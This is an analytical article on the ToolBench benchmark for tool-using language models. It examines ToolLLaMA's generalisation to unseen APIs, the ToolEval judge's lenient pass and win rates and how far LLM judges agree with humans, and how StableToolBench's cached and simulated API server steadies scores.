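The top three rows come from Qin and colleagues, who also report an average NDCG@5 of 84.9 for their retriever. The last row comes from *ToolWeaver* (Fang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which used a catalogue of 46,985 APIs. That is nearly three times ToolBench's official count, presumably because it includes many APIs that the original filter had removed. The larger catalogue may explain much of the steep drop on I3. The repository's example commands search a separate pool of APIs for I1, and a pool made only for I3 would probably be much smaller than the full catalogue. But Fang and colleagues also quote an earlier paper that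 measured 52.0 for the same retriever on I3, so catalogue size may not fully explain the drop.

NDCG also depends on which APIs ChatGPT labeled relevant. If ChatGPT listed SkyCast but not an equally good weather API, the retriever gets no credit for ranking the other API first.

### The 2023 results

This table shows the pass rates, in percent, that Qin and colleagues published. It omits Vicuna and Alpaca, whose pass rates were all zero. All rows except the last use the oracle set.

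| | Average | I1-Inst. | I1-Tool | I1-Cat. | I2-Inst. | I2-Cat. | I3-Inst. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-2, ReACT | 6.8 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude-2, DFSDT | 22.6 | 20.5 | 31.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 20.5 | 28.0 |
| Text-Davinci-003, ReACT | 16.5 | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 | 14.5 | 24.0 |
| Text-Davinci-003, DFSDT | 43.1 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 37.0 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
| ChatGPT, ReACT | 40.2 | 41.5 | 44.0 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 22.0 |
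| ChatGPT, DFSDT | 64.8 | 54.5 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 75.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4, ReACT | 57.2 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 72.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4, DFSDT | 71.1 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 | 79.5 | 77.5 | 71.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, ReACT | 29.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 30.5 | 31.5 | 25.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 66.7 | 57.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT, retrieved APIs | 67.3 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 60.5 | 81.5 | 68.5 | 65.0 |

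With DFSDT and the oracle set, ToolLLaMA's pass rate on I1 rises from 57.0% on Inst. to 61.0% on Tool and 62.0% on Cat., and it is 77.0% on both I2 sets. If the model had merely memorized its training tools, its pass rate should have fallen from Inst. to Tool, and probably further on Cat. Qin and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes to tools it has never seen.

### Were the unseen tools just easier?

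The I1-Inst. tasks may be harder, which would explain the rise more plausibly than a model doing better because a tool is unfamiliar. If so, the difference in difficulty could hide a real drop in performance on new tools.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 were not fine-tuned on ToolBench's training set, so the three conditions should make no difference to them. *EcoAct* (2024) calls the distinctions between the conditions "minimal" for the same reason, since its method needs no training data. But with DFSDT, both models also have their lowest I1 score on I1-Inst., by 6 points or more. The sets therefore seem to differ in difficulty, which makes the gap between ToolLLaMA and ChatGPT more useful than ToolLLaMA's score alone.

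On that measure, ToolLLaMA goes from 2.5 points ahead of ChatGPT on I1-Inst. to 4.0 behind on I1-Tool, where the tools are new, but it is 1.5 ahead on I1-Cat., where they should be even less familiar. With ReACT, ToolLLaMA's deficit shrinks from 16.5 points on I1-Inst. to 15.0 on I1-Tool and 11.5 on I1-Cat. Chance could easily produce shifts of this size with 200 tasks per set. Unequal difficulty therefore explains why the scores rise, but correcting for it does not reveal a consistent loss on unseen tools.

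### Does a pass mean success?

All of this assumes that a higher pass rate means more completed tasks, but the I2 results give reason to doubt it. I2 requests need several tools, so they should be harder than requests that need one, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and ToolLLaMA all have their highest pass rates on I2 when they use DFSDT.

Guo and colleagues had three language models judge which test tasks were solvable. The models judged 153 to 163 of the 200 tasks in each I1 set solvable, but only 106 in I2-Inst. and 124 in I2-Cat. ToolLLaMA's 77.0% pass rate on I2-Inst. means it passed 154 tasks, at least 48 of which the panel had not judged solvable. The panel may have been too strict, since a task apparently needed all three votes. Still, pass rates are highest on the sets with the fewest apparently solvable tasks. This may be partly because ToolEval can pass a model for giving up on a task it classifies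 as impossible.

Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, removed this way of passing. They checked the test instructions by hand, kept the 632 that the catalogue's APIs could meet, and counted only solved tasks as passes, with GPT-4 as the judge. The average for ToolLLaMA with DFSDT and the oracle set then fell from 66.7% to 25.6%. Multi-tool tasks were now harder than single-tool ones, as one would expect. ToolLLaMA scored 29.4%, 31.8% and 37.1% on the I1 sets, 19.6% and 22.4% on I2, and 13.2% on I3.

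The comparison with ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 model) can be repeated with the stricter scoring. The table shows ToolLLaMA's score minus ChatGPT's, in points, with both models using DFSDT. Guo and colleagues scored only the tasks judged solvable and, like Du's group, used a version of GPT-4 as the judge.

| Scoring by | I1-Inst. | I1-Tool | I1-Cat. | I2-Inst. | I2-Cat. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | +2.5 | −4.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +5.5 |
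| Du and colleagues | −9.7 | −8.4 | −11.5 | −12.2 | −3.1 |
| Guo and colleagues | −15.8 | −18.2 | −16.6 | −19.4 | −8.3 |

ToolLLaMA no longer matches ChatGPT on any test set. But its gap to ChatGPT on I1 is about the same for familiar and unfamiliar tools, and on I2 the gap is smaller for unseen categories under all three ways of scoring. So the claim that ToolLLaMA generalizes is better supported than the claim that it performs almost on par with ChatGPT. What it learned from ToolBench seems to carry over to new tools in the same format, but it learned less than the original pass rates suggest.

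### Why would retrieved APIs beat the oracle set?

ToolLLaMA passed 67.3% of tasks with the retriever's five APIs and 66.7% with the oracle set. This is odd, since the instructions had been written for the oracle APIs. Qin and colleagues explain that many oracle APIs have close substitutes that work better, and that the retriever finds them. This is plausible for a catalogue with so many overlapping services. They also call the result "robust evidence" of the retriever's quality, but a difference of 8 tasks out of 1,100 seems too small to support that claim.

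The average also combines larger gains and losses on individual test sets. Retrieval raised the score by 7.0 points on I1-Inst., 3.0 on I1-Tool and 4.5 on I2-Inst., but lowered it by 1.5 on I1-Cat., 8.5 on I2-Cat. and 1.0 on I3-Inst. Scores fell on both unseen-category sets, perhaps because the retriever was trained on ToolBench and had not seen those categories either.

The scoring could also have inflated the retriever's results, because poor retrieval could raise the pass rate. When Du and colleagues supplied randomly chosen APIs, the pass rate under the original formula was 99.0%, because the judge declared nearly every task unsolvable and the formula counted those tasks as passes. Their stricter scoring reverses the order, with ToolLLaMA averaging 25.6% with the oracle set and 22.9% with retrieved APIs. GPT-4 loses more, falling from 38.9% to 31.8%. ToolLLaMA's largest loss is again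 on I2-Cat., at 7.3 points.

The retriever is still much better than a generic one. When the same researchers replaced it with OpenAI's embedding model, ToolLLaMA's average fell to 8.5%.

### New tools from outside ToolBench

Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on APIBench, whose APIs load machine-learning models from three online hubs. ToolLLaMA had not trained on any of APIBench's APIs or instructions. The scoring compares the structure of each call with an answer key, so it needs no model judge. Given the correct API, ToolLLaMA wrote a matching call in 88.8%, 85.9% and 88.6% of cases on the three hubs. Gorilla, a LLaMA model trained on APIBench, did so in 89.3%, 93.0% and 94.2%. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that ToolLLaMA can use unfamiliar documentation, though each task needs only one call and no planning. When ToolLLaMA relied on its own retriever, accuracy fell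 to between 16.8% and 51.2%, so finding the right API was the harder part.

In *ToLeaP*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) reach a much less favorable conclusion. They retrained ToolLLaMA from a newer base model, LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on tools from other benchmarks. One test used RapidAPI functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which come from the same marketplace as ToolBench's. The model failed 25.7% of these cases. The paper gives the count as "28 out of 70", which would be 40%, but the 28 is probably a misprint for 18, since 18 out of 70 is 25.7%. On two other benchmarks, the error rates were 22.9% and 86.6%. On BFCL, models most often failed by copying details from the request straight into the parameters without checking what format the API required.

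Chen, Song and colleagues see this as a failure to generalize, and argue that a person who had mastered 16,000 tools would adapt quickly to new ones. But an error rate on new tools can show a failure to generalize only when compared with an error rate on familiar tools. By ToolEval's count, the original ToolLLaMA failed 39.0% of the I1-Tool tasks and 43.0% of the I1-Inst. tasks, so failing a quarter of the tasks in a different test is not obviously worse.

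Their detailed results suggest that ToolBench training made almost no difference to the newer LLaMA-3.1 model's performance on BFCL. On the summary score for single-turn calls, the retrained ToolLLaMA gets 84.98%, and the ordinary LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 84.75%. On the multi-turn tasks, they get 7.25% and 6.88%. The errors on RapidAPI functions may therefore have more to do with LLaMA-3.1 than with ToolBench training. They still show that training on 16,000 APIs does not guarantee competence with a new one.

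### Unseen by which model?

ToolBench's training set defines the three conditions, so they describe what a model has been trained on only if it learned to use tools from that set. Even for ToolLLaMA, "unseen" means only that something was absent from ToolBench's training set. RapidAPI is a public website, and LLaMA-2's pretraining data may have included some of its documentation.

Newer methods use "unseen" even more loosely. Fang and colleagues report results on the unseen-tool and unseen-category sets, but their model, ToolWeaver, selects a tool by generating a short code rather than by reading a list of APIs in its prompt. Every tool in the catalogue needs a code before testing begins, so a tool in I1-Tool can be new to the model only in the sense that no training example showed how to use it. A tool added later would need its own code before ToolWeaver could select it.

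Their results also include ToolGen, an earlier system that gives each tool a new word in the model's vocabulary. ToolGen's scores are mixed evidence of a loss on new tools, which ToolLLaMA did not clearly show. On tasks judged solvable, ToolGen passes 53.0% of I1-Inst. and 45.4% of I1-Tool, while GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model used with a retriever, stays almost level at 52.3% and 53.2%. But ToolGen passes 55.6% of I1-Cat., where the loss should be at least as large.

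Outsiders cannot tell which of the six test sets are new to a commercial model, because developers rarely disclose their training data. The test instructions have been online since 2023, so a recent model may have been trained on the questions in I1-Cat. as well as the tools.

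## How does ToolEval decide whether a model has succeeded?

Because APIs change and many solution paths can be valid, ToolBench has a judge, ToolEval, instead of an answer key. Qin and colleagues considered human grading too slow, and modeled ToolEval on AlpacaEval, an earlier evaluator that uses a language model to grade chatbots. It produces two scores:

- The *pass rate* is the share of instructions that a model completes within a limited budget.
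- The *win rate* is the share on which ChatGPT prefers the model's solution path to that of a reference model.

"Completes" has a looser meaning here than most readers would expect.

### What counts as a pass

The judge first decides whether the instruction is solvable. Under the published rules, an instruction is solvable if, for example, at least one of the provided tools could help with it, and unsolvable if all the APIs are irrelevant or the request contains invalid information, such as a bad email address. The judge then looks at how the model finished and labels the path Pass, Fail or Unsure.

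| Instruction | Last step | What happened | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable | Final answer | The answer completely resolves the request | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | The tools returned valid information, but the answer is incomplete or a refusal | Fail |
| Solvable | Final answer | The model tried every API and got nothing valid, and the answer is no help or a refusal | Pass |
| Solvable | Final answer | The judge cannot tell whether the answer resolves the request | Unsure |
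| Solvable | Gives up | The model tried all the APIs extensively and got nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | Gives up | The model called only a few APIs, or got valid information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer resolves the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The answer is a refusal | Pass |
| Unsolvable | Final answer | The model made the answer up | Fail |
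| Unsolvable | Gives up | Anything | Pass |

Six of the ten outcomes count as passes, but the user gets what they asked for in only two of those six. There is a reasonable argument for passing the other four. If both services in the Hailee Steinfeld example were down, no model could find out where to stream the film, and a model that tried both and said it couldn't find the answer would have behaved better than one that invented an answer. A pass therefore means roughly that the model did as well as its tools allowed. That is worth measuring, but readers comparing pass rates in a table will probably assume they show the share of tasks completed.

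The rules also don't cover every case. Suppose a model calls two of its five APIs, gets an error from each, and apologizes in its final answer. It does not qualify for the pass given for trying every API. The rule for incomplete answers does not apply because the model received no valid information, so ChatGPT has to pick a label without a rule.

For each path, Qin and colleagues had ChatGPT make at least four predictions and took the majority. Voting reduces random error. If each prediction had a 65% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of five would be right 76% of the time. But ChatGPT reads the same path under the same rules each time, so it probably repeats many of its mistakes, and voting doesn't correct those.

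### The rules in the software

*EcoAct* prints the judge's prompts, which it took over from ToolBench, and they do not quite match the published rules. There are three:

1. The *task prompt* contains the request and the available tools. A task is solvable if the tools are enough for it. It is unsolvable if the request has invalid information or needs more information, such as the name of a restaurant to navigate to. The judge can also answer "Unsure".
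2. The *answer prompt* contains only the request and the final answer. An apology counts as unsolved. Any other answer can be solved, unsolved or unsure.
3. The *execution prompt* adds the details of the API calls. The answer is unsolved if every call returned an error, or if the responses show that the answer is not true.

The execution prompt is presumably used only when the answer prompt returns "Unsure". If so, the judge could mark a task as solved based on an invented answer that sounds complete, without being given any API responses.

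Guo and colleagues describe how the software, in a version they call ToolEval2, turns these labels into a result:

| | Answer solved | Answer unsolved | Answer unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solvable | pass | fail | random |
| Task unsure | pass | random | random |
| Task unsolvable | pass | pass | pass |

The bottom row is more lenient than the published rules, because a made-up answer to an unsolvable task now passes. The top row is stricter, because a model that tries every API, gets only errors and says so now fails. It would pass under the published rules, but its apology counts as unsolved under the answer prompt.

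As a result, if the judge notices that an instruction lacks necessary details, the model passes no matter what it does. Many of the test instructions lack such details.

### How unsolvable tasks raise the score

Ignoring the unsure cases, Du and colleagues write the original pass rate as:

pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) ÷ (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

Here "solved" and "unsolved" refer only to tasks that the judge considers solvable. Let *u* be the share of all tasks that it labels unsolvable, and *s* the share of the remaining tasks that the model solves. Then:

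pass rate = *u* + (1 − *u*)*s*

If the judge labels a fraction *u* of tasks unsolvable and a model solves a fraction *s* of the rest, the model's pass rate exceeds *s* by *u*(1 − *s*), so weak models gain the most. For example, if 30% of tasks are labeled unsolvable, a model that solves 20% of the rest gets a pass rate of 44% and one that solves 60% gets 72%, which reduces the gap between them from 40 points to 28.

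The problem is worse because *u* can differ between models. The task prompt asks whether the available tools are enough, so *u* depends on which APIs the model receives. This is how Du and colleagues got a pass rate of 99.0% with randomly chosen APIs.

Their correction leaves out the question of solvability and asks only whether the answer resolves the request:

pass rate = solved ÷ (solved + unsolved)

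A model fails every impossible task under this formula, so Du and colleagues cut the test set to 632 tasks. They removed 468, including 62 of the 100 in I3. Most of the removed tasks lacked essential information, contained fake parameters such as non-existent web addresses, named a specific API, or were too broad to evaluate.

Removing these tasks made little difference to ToolLLaMA's score. With retrieved APIs, it averaged 20.4% under the new formula on all 1,100 tasks and 22.9% on the 632 that Du and colleagues kept. The formula does not explain the whole drop from the original 67.3%, because they also switched to GPT-4 as the judge and some APIs had probably stopped working by then.

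Some of the removed tasks were possible. GPT-4 with ToolBench's retriever solved about 378 of the full 1,100 tasks and 233 of the 632 that Du and colleagues kept, based on the percentages they report. If the two results come from the same run, it solved about 145 of the 468 removed tasks, or 31%, which is not far below its 37% on the kept tasks. The judge may have accepted some bad answers, but the criteria also excluded requests that name an API or are very broad, which a model can often fulfill. The corrected pass rate is much closer to the ordinary meaning of success, but it still depends on one group's view of which requests are fair.

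### A higher pass rate without more solved tasks

On 4 February 2024, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 six times on the 200 I1-Inst. tasks and also used GPT-3.5 as the judge. Three runs used what they call chain of thought, which appears to be ReACT, since the original score they quote for it is ToolBench's ReACT score. The other three used depth-first search.

| Run | Tasks labeled unsolvable | Answers labeled solved | Pass rate | Win rate |
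|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0% | 50.0% |
| Chain of thought, 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5% | 46.5% |
| Chain of thought, 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5% | 53.0% |
| Depth-first, 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5% | 54.0% |
| Depth-first, 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5% | 48.0% |
| Depth-first, 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0% | 56.0% |

The first depth-first run had two fewer solved answers than the first chain-of-thought run, but its pass rate was 17.5 points higher. With 200 tasks, each unsolvable label adds half a point to the score, so the 23 labels in the chain-of-thought run added 11.5 points and the 68 in the depth-first run added 34. That difference is 22.5 points, 5 more than the whole rise, so everything else must have lowered the score by 5 points.

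Depth-first search raised the pass rate from 34.0% to 50.7%, but it raised the number of solved answers only from 18.3 to 19.7, averaged over three runs with each method. Applying Du and colleagues' formula to all 200 tasks, and counting unsure answers as unsolved, gives 9.2% without depth-first search and 9.8% with it.

The tasks were the same in all six runs, so the number judged unsolvable should have been about the same. Some variation is normal for a model judge, but the two methods' counts do not overlap. The task prompt in *EcoAct* does not include the model's solution, so it is unclear how the search method could have affected the label. Guo and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 is not good enough to serve as the judge.

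Their counts also do not fully explain their pass rates. The first chain-of-thought run had 23 unsolvable tasks, 19 solved answers, 9 unsure tasks and 11 unsure answers. Even if these were all different tasks and every random outcome was a pass, the total would be 62, or 31.0%, but the reported rate is 33.0%. The description leaves out some step, perhaps one involving repeated voting.

Many APIs were already failing by then, which partly explains why so few answers were solved. When Guo and colleagues tested ToolBench's catalogue, only 44.4% of calls succeeded. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much DFSDT helped when the APIs still worked. Other results suggest that it helps, but less than the original pass rates imply. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, DFSDT added 24.6 points to ChatGPT's average and 13.9 to GPT-4's. With the corrected formula, Du and colleagues found gains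 of 5.2 points for GPT-3.5 and 9.3 for GPT-4. Guo and colleagues found gains of 16.4 and 10.3 points on the *solvable pass rate*, which uses only tasks judged solvable in advance.

### What counts as a win

A pass rate gives equal credit to a bare answer and an excellent one. The win rate is meant to capture the difference by comparing two solution paths for the same instruction. If only one path passed, it wins. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT chooses between them using six criteria:

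- *Information richness:* the final answer contains what the user needs.
- *Factuality:* the answer accurately describes what the model did and what failed.
- *Reasoning:* if the request is unresolved, the answer explains why in accurate detail.
- *Milestones:* the model reached more milestones along the way.
- *Exploration:* the model tried more of the potentially useful APIs.
- *Cost:* the model made fewer redundant calls, if both paths used the same number of APIs.

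The last three criteria concern the path rather than the answer, and a user might not care about them at all. The exploration criterion also favors DFSDT, which tries more APIs by design. The rules do not weight the criteria or define a milestone, so ChatGPT has to decide, for example, whether a slightly richer answer outweighs a wider search.

ChatGPT again makes at least four predictions and the majority decides, but this time it can also call a tie. In their main results, Qin and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side, so two equally good models should each score about 50%. All win rates are measured against ChatGPT using ReACT. ChatGPT with DFSDT won 56.9% of its comparisons and tied 14.7%, so its published win rate is 56.9 plus half of 14.7, or 64.3%.

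A model can win many comparisons without completing many tasks. Claude-2 with ReACT passed only 6.8% of instructions but won 30.7% of its comparisons with ChatGPT outright. It could not have won where it failed and ChatGPT passed. If the same pass labels apply to both scores, then in at least 24% of all comparisons both models failed and the judge preferred Claude-2's failure. That preference may well reflect something useful, such as a more honest explanation, but this is a different ability from completing the task.

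Mistakes in the pass labels also carry over to the win rate, since a path labeled as a pass always beats one labeled as a fail. The win rate is noisy too. Guo and colleagues compared each of the six runs above with the first chain-of-thought run. The other two chain-of-thought runs scored 46.5% and 53.0%, although the method was the same. One depth-first run scored 48.0%, which would suggest that depth-first search is slightly worse, while the other two suggest that it is better.

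### How often does the judge agree with people?

Three groups compared the judge with human graders. Their results look contradictory, but they asked different questions about different samples.

| | Question | Sample | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Did the path pass? | 300 instructions for each of three methods | 87.1% | |
| Qin and colleagues | Which path is better? | 300 instructions, ReACT against DFSDT | 80.3% | |
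| Guo and colleagues | Is the task solvable? | 100 questions | 65% | 80% |
| Guo and colleagues | Does the answer solve it? | 50 questions | 68% | 74% |
| Guo and colleagues | Which path is better? | 50 questions | 56% | 78% |
| Du and colleagues | Does the answer solve it? | AnyTool's answers to I1-Inst. tasks | 73.9% | 96.5% |

The 87.1% figure is how often ChatGPT and the human graders agreed on the final pass label. The human graders presumably followed the same rules as ChatGPT, which allow a model to pass by giving up. If so, high agreement means that ChatGPT applies the rules much as people do, not that 87% of the paths it passes are completed tasks. Some of the agreement is also due to chance. The three methods had pass rates between 65% and 71%, and two graders who passed that many paths at random would agree about 56% of the time.

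Guo and colleagues tested the separate decisions behind a pass label, using three human annotators to establish the correct answers. GPT-3.5 was right on 65% of the questions about whether a task was solvable, a serious weakness because a task labelled unsolvable automatically passes. On comparisons it was right 56% of the time, little better than chance. GPT-4 Turbo did clearly better on comparisons, but in judging whether an answer solved the task, it was right only three more times out of 50 than GPT-3.5. Guo and colleagues say that GPT-4 "significantly outperforms" GPT-3.5 on both decisions, but the margin of error on 50 questions is about 12 points, so the sample supports the claim only for comparisons.

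The 96.5% agreement comes from the easiest conditions. The percentages match a sample of 115, the number of I1-Inst. tasks that Du and colleagues kept after their manual check, which would mean GPT-4 disagreed with people on only four. Each task involved a single tool, the doubtful tasks had already been removed, and all the answers came from AnyTool, Du and colleagues' own GPT-4 system for finding and calling APIs. Guo and colleagues drew their questions from their various experiments, which probably included more borderline cases.

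AnyTool also uses GPT-4 to check its own answers, and tries again if GPT-4 marks the request as unresolved. It could therefore end up with answers that pass GPT-4's check but would not satisfy a person. The close agreement with people suggests that this rarely happened on I1-Inst. Du and colleagues report no similar comparison for I3, where AnyTool's lead over the other methods is largest.

Human experts also often disagreed about which of two solution paths was better. Qin and colleagues do not report how often, so ToolEval's 80.3% agreement with humans on comparisons is hard to interpret. If two experts agree only 80% of the time, ToolEval can hardly do better, but if they agree 95% of the time, it has a lot of room to improve. Qin and colleagues write that there is "still a long way to go" before the evaluation of tool use is fair.

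### Are newer judges more reliable?

GPT-3.5 is long outdated, but a newer judge has not clearly done better. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains models to make tool calls in parallel, uses Qwen3-235B to judge answers during training. On 100 solution paths, this judge agreed with human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility, compared with the 87.1% from 2023, though the questions are different. The paths were also reference solutions, so most were probably good, and a judge that approved nearly everything could have scored well.

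Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentJudgeBench* that the single agreement figures reported in earlier work, including the 87.1%, don't show how much a judge's accuracy depends on the task. They tested this on 3,808 synthetic business tasks. Each task has a correct sequence of tool calls and a request written in easy, medium and hard versions, the harder ones being more ambiguous. Five models wrote sequences of calls, and six judges scored each sequence 0, 0.5 or 1 on four points: the choice of tools, the parameter names, the order of the calls, and whether they covered the whole request. A program scored the same four points by comparing the sequence with the correct one. A judge's *alignment* is 100% minus the average difference between its scores and the program's.

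All the judges became less accurate as the requests got harder. Verma and colleagues report that on hard requests, when the judges could not see the correct sequence, all six were between 77% and 82% accurate, including both a 20-billion-parameter open model and GPT-5.4. Their detailed results range more widely, from 69.0% to 84.6%, and depend more on the model being judged than on the judge. The judges scored between 83.3% and 84.6% on sequences by Llama-3.3-70B, but only between 69.0% and 73.3% on those by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B.

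Errors that depend on the model being judged can distort rankings, because they do not cancel out in a comparison of two models. The judges were told to give full marks by default, and seem to have been too generous to the weak models. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, alignment rose by 5.6 points for SmolLM3-3B but by only 0.4 for Llama-3.3-70B.

Voting did not help, even between different models. On hard requests without the correct sequence, the six judges together reached 79.5%, compared with 79.8% for the best single judge. The judges evidently make many of the same mistakes, so ToolEval's repeated votes from one model probably do not remove many errors either.

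Showing the judge a correct solution does not always help. It lowered alignment by an average of 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues think these judges relied too heavily on the order of calls in the reference solution and marked down other sequences that would have worked equally well. Qin and colleagues had this problem in mind when they decided against fixed solutions.

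These results do not transfer directly to ToolEval, because the judges saw only planned calls, with no API responses or final answers, and were compared against a program rather than a person. In a check of 120 hard records, the program agreed with a human annotator 92.7% of the time overall, but only 82.5% of the time on parameters, where it penalized harmless extra ones.

A checklist may work better than a complete reference solution. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the judge receives a list of subgoals for each task and decides, by majority vote over several runs, whether the model achieved each one. Its agreement with human raters, corrected for chance, was between 0.84 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers counted every case that the human found ambiguous as agreement. ToolBench has no such lists, but someone could write them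 without specifying the answers. For the Hailee Steinfeld request, the subgoals might be to name one of her recent films and to say where it is streaming in the US. These subgoals would still apply after the correct film and service had changed.

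## Why do scores change when the APIs behind the test change?

ToolBench's test instructions are fixed, but they rely on web services that change. If the company that runs Search By Title closes it, starts charging for it or renames a parameter, a model that could find out in 2023 where to stream Hailee Steinfeld's film now gets an error message. Its score can fall even though the model is the same, so a low score might mean a weak model or just a late test date. Guo and colleagues built StableToolBench to remove this ambiguity, and began by measuring the problem.

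### How many APIs still worked?

In early 2024, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write calls to the APIs in ToolBench's catalogue and sorted the replies by keywords such as "404" or "unauthorized". Only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others returned an error that the researchers classed as "not available", and a few needed authorization that ToolBench's shared access key did not provide.

The benchmark's own software caused many of these failures, so they don't show that more than half of the APIs had died. Of the 8,095 calls classed as "not available", 4,247 failed because the software mishandled its local copy of the documentation, a fault that Guo and colleagues later fixed. If they made one call per API, this fault accounts for about 26% of all calls, and about 30% failed for other reasons. Ma and colleagues' later test, in which 60% of 11,302 APIs worked, also suggests that 44.4%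 understates the share of working APIs. But a model under test would have received an error from every failed call, whatever the cause.

Guo and colleagues also repeated four of the original I1-Inst. experiments and found lower pass rates in all of them. GPT-3.5's pass rate fell from 41.5% to 35.2% without depth-first search and from 54.5% to 53.2% with it. Their appendix gives the first change as −32.5%, but a fall from 41.5% to 35.2% is a relative drop of 15.2%. A relative drop of 32.5% would give a score of 28.0%. The printed 35.2% is more likely to be right, because three other runs of the same method scored between 31.5% and 37.5%.

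Neither drop is large for a set of 200 tasks. However, the pass rate is a poor way to detect dead APIs, because ToolEval also passes models on tasks it labels unsolvable.

Guo and colleagues got better evidence from a controlled experiment. They took the tools that still worked and disabled none, 10%, 20% or 50% of them at random. A disabled tool returned only a message that it had not given any useful information. Performance on I1-Inst., measured with a stricter score than the pass rate, dropped considerably as they disabled more tools. The models, tasks and judge were the same throughout, so the disabled tools must have caused the drop.

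Some APIs were already failing when Qin's group ran the original tests. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) regraded solution paths released with ToolBench and found many failed calls, including one that returned a web page headed "Oops! An Error Occurred". The 2023 scores therefore also depended on which services were working at the time.

### A server that always answers

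StableToolBench puts a *virtual API server* between the model and RapidAPI. It handles each call as follows:

1. It looks for the call in a cache, which files past responses by category, tool, API name and arguments. If the same call is there, the server returns the stored response.
2. If not, it calls the real API and returns the response if the call succeeds.
3. If the real call fails, GPT-4 Turbo writes a response, using the API's documentation and up to five example calls from the cache.
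4. The server stores the new response, real or simulated, so that the same call gets the same response next time.

Guo and colleagues started the cache with calls from ToolBench's training and test records, then added calls from their own experiments. After they filtered out invalid responses, the cache held 164,980 entries, 83% of them from the experiments. They kept some error messages to make the server more realistic.

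The cache makes tests repeatable only while everyone uses the same copy. If two laboratories download it and test different new models, their copies fill up with different simulated responses, and the same call can later get a different answer from each copy. Step 2 also requires an access key from the ToolBench team. In the code repository, Guo and colleagues give a contact address for people who have waited a long time for a key. Without a key, any call that is not in the cache presumably goes to the simulator.

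The simulator also makes the test easier in one respect. It runs GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to leave the error field empty, to write 100 to 200 words with "rich information", and to ignore example responses that are empty or useless. If a model calls Search By Title with "America" as the country when the API accepts only two-letter country codes, the real service might reject the call. The simulator is instructed to return something useful anyway, so a model can get credit for a call that would have failed.

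### A fixed list of 765 tasks

Stable responses would not help much if the judge still decided during each test which tasks were solvable, so Guo and colleagues decided this in advance. They asked GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 whether each of the 1,100 instructions contained valid and sufficient information and whether the available tools could carry it out. This left 765 solvable tasks, including 61 of the 100 in I3.

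It is unclear how many votes a task needed. The paper requires "more than two" of the three models, which would mean all of them, but on the project page Guo and colleagues describe a majority vote, for which two would be enough. The models are also not especially reliable, as between 71% and 82% of their decisions match those of people. Still, a fixed list with some mistakes is better for comparing models than a list that changes with every run. Researchers still use the fixed list, for example in the 2026 paper *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction*.

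The first of StableToolBench's two scores is the *solvable pass rate*, or SoPR. GPT-4 labels each final answer as solved, unsolved or unsure, and the score is:

SoPR = (solved + ½ × unsure) ÷ number of solvable tasks

This differs from the published definition, which gives solved, unsolved and unsure answers 1, 0.5 and 0 points "respectively". Taken literally, that definition gives an unsolved answer half a point and an unsure one nothing. The same wording appears on the project page and in *CodeTool* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which uses the score to test a method that calls tools by writing code.

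Judging by the published results, the last two values are almost certainly swapped. When Guo and colleagues regraded ToolLLaMA's released answers, it scored exactly zero on I3. If unsolved answers earned half a point, GPT-4o could only have produced that score by labeling all 61 answers "unsure". Some answers do seem to earn half a point, though. GPT-4 with depth-first search averaged 66.4% on I3 over three evaluations of 61 tasks, which is 121.5 points out of 183.

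The second score is the *solvable win rate*, or SoWR. It works like ToolEval's win rate, but covers only the solvable tasks and uses GPT-4 as the judge. The reference model is again GPT-3.5 without depth-first search.

The table shows the average SoPR for four models, in percent. The scores in the two columns appear to come from the same answers, which the models produced in February 2024, graded by different versions of GPT-4 Turbo.

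| | First judge | Second judge, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), chain of thought | 49.1 | 46.6 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023), depth-first | 68.1 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), chain of thought | 55.4 | 48.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023), depth-first | 69.7 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | 60.8 | 53.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, depth-first | 73.2 | 60.6 |
| ToolLLaMA, chain of thought | 38.9 | 33.9 |
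| ToolLLaMA, depth-first | 58.7 | 46.6 |

Guo and colleagues changed the judge because they found its first version could give unstable results. With the new judge, GPT-4 Turbo's depth-first score fell by 12.6 points, which put it behind GPT-3.5. A stable server cannot prevent score changes caused by changing the judge.

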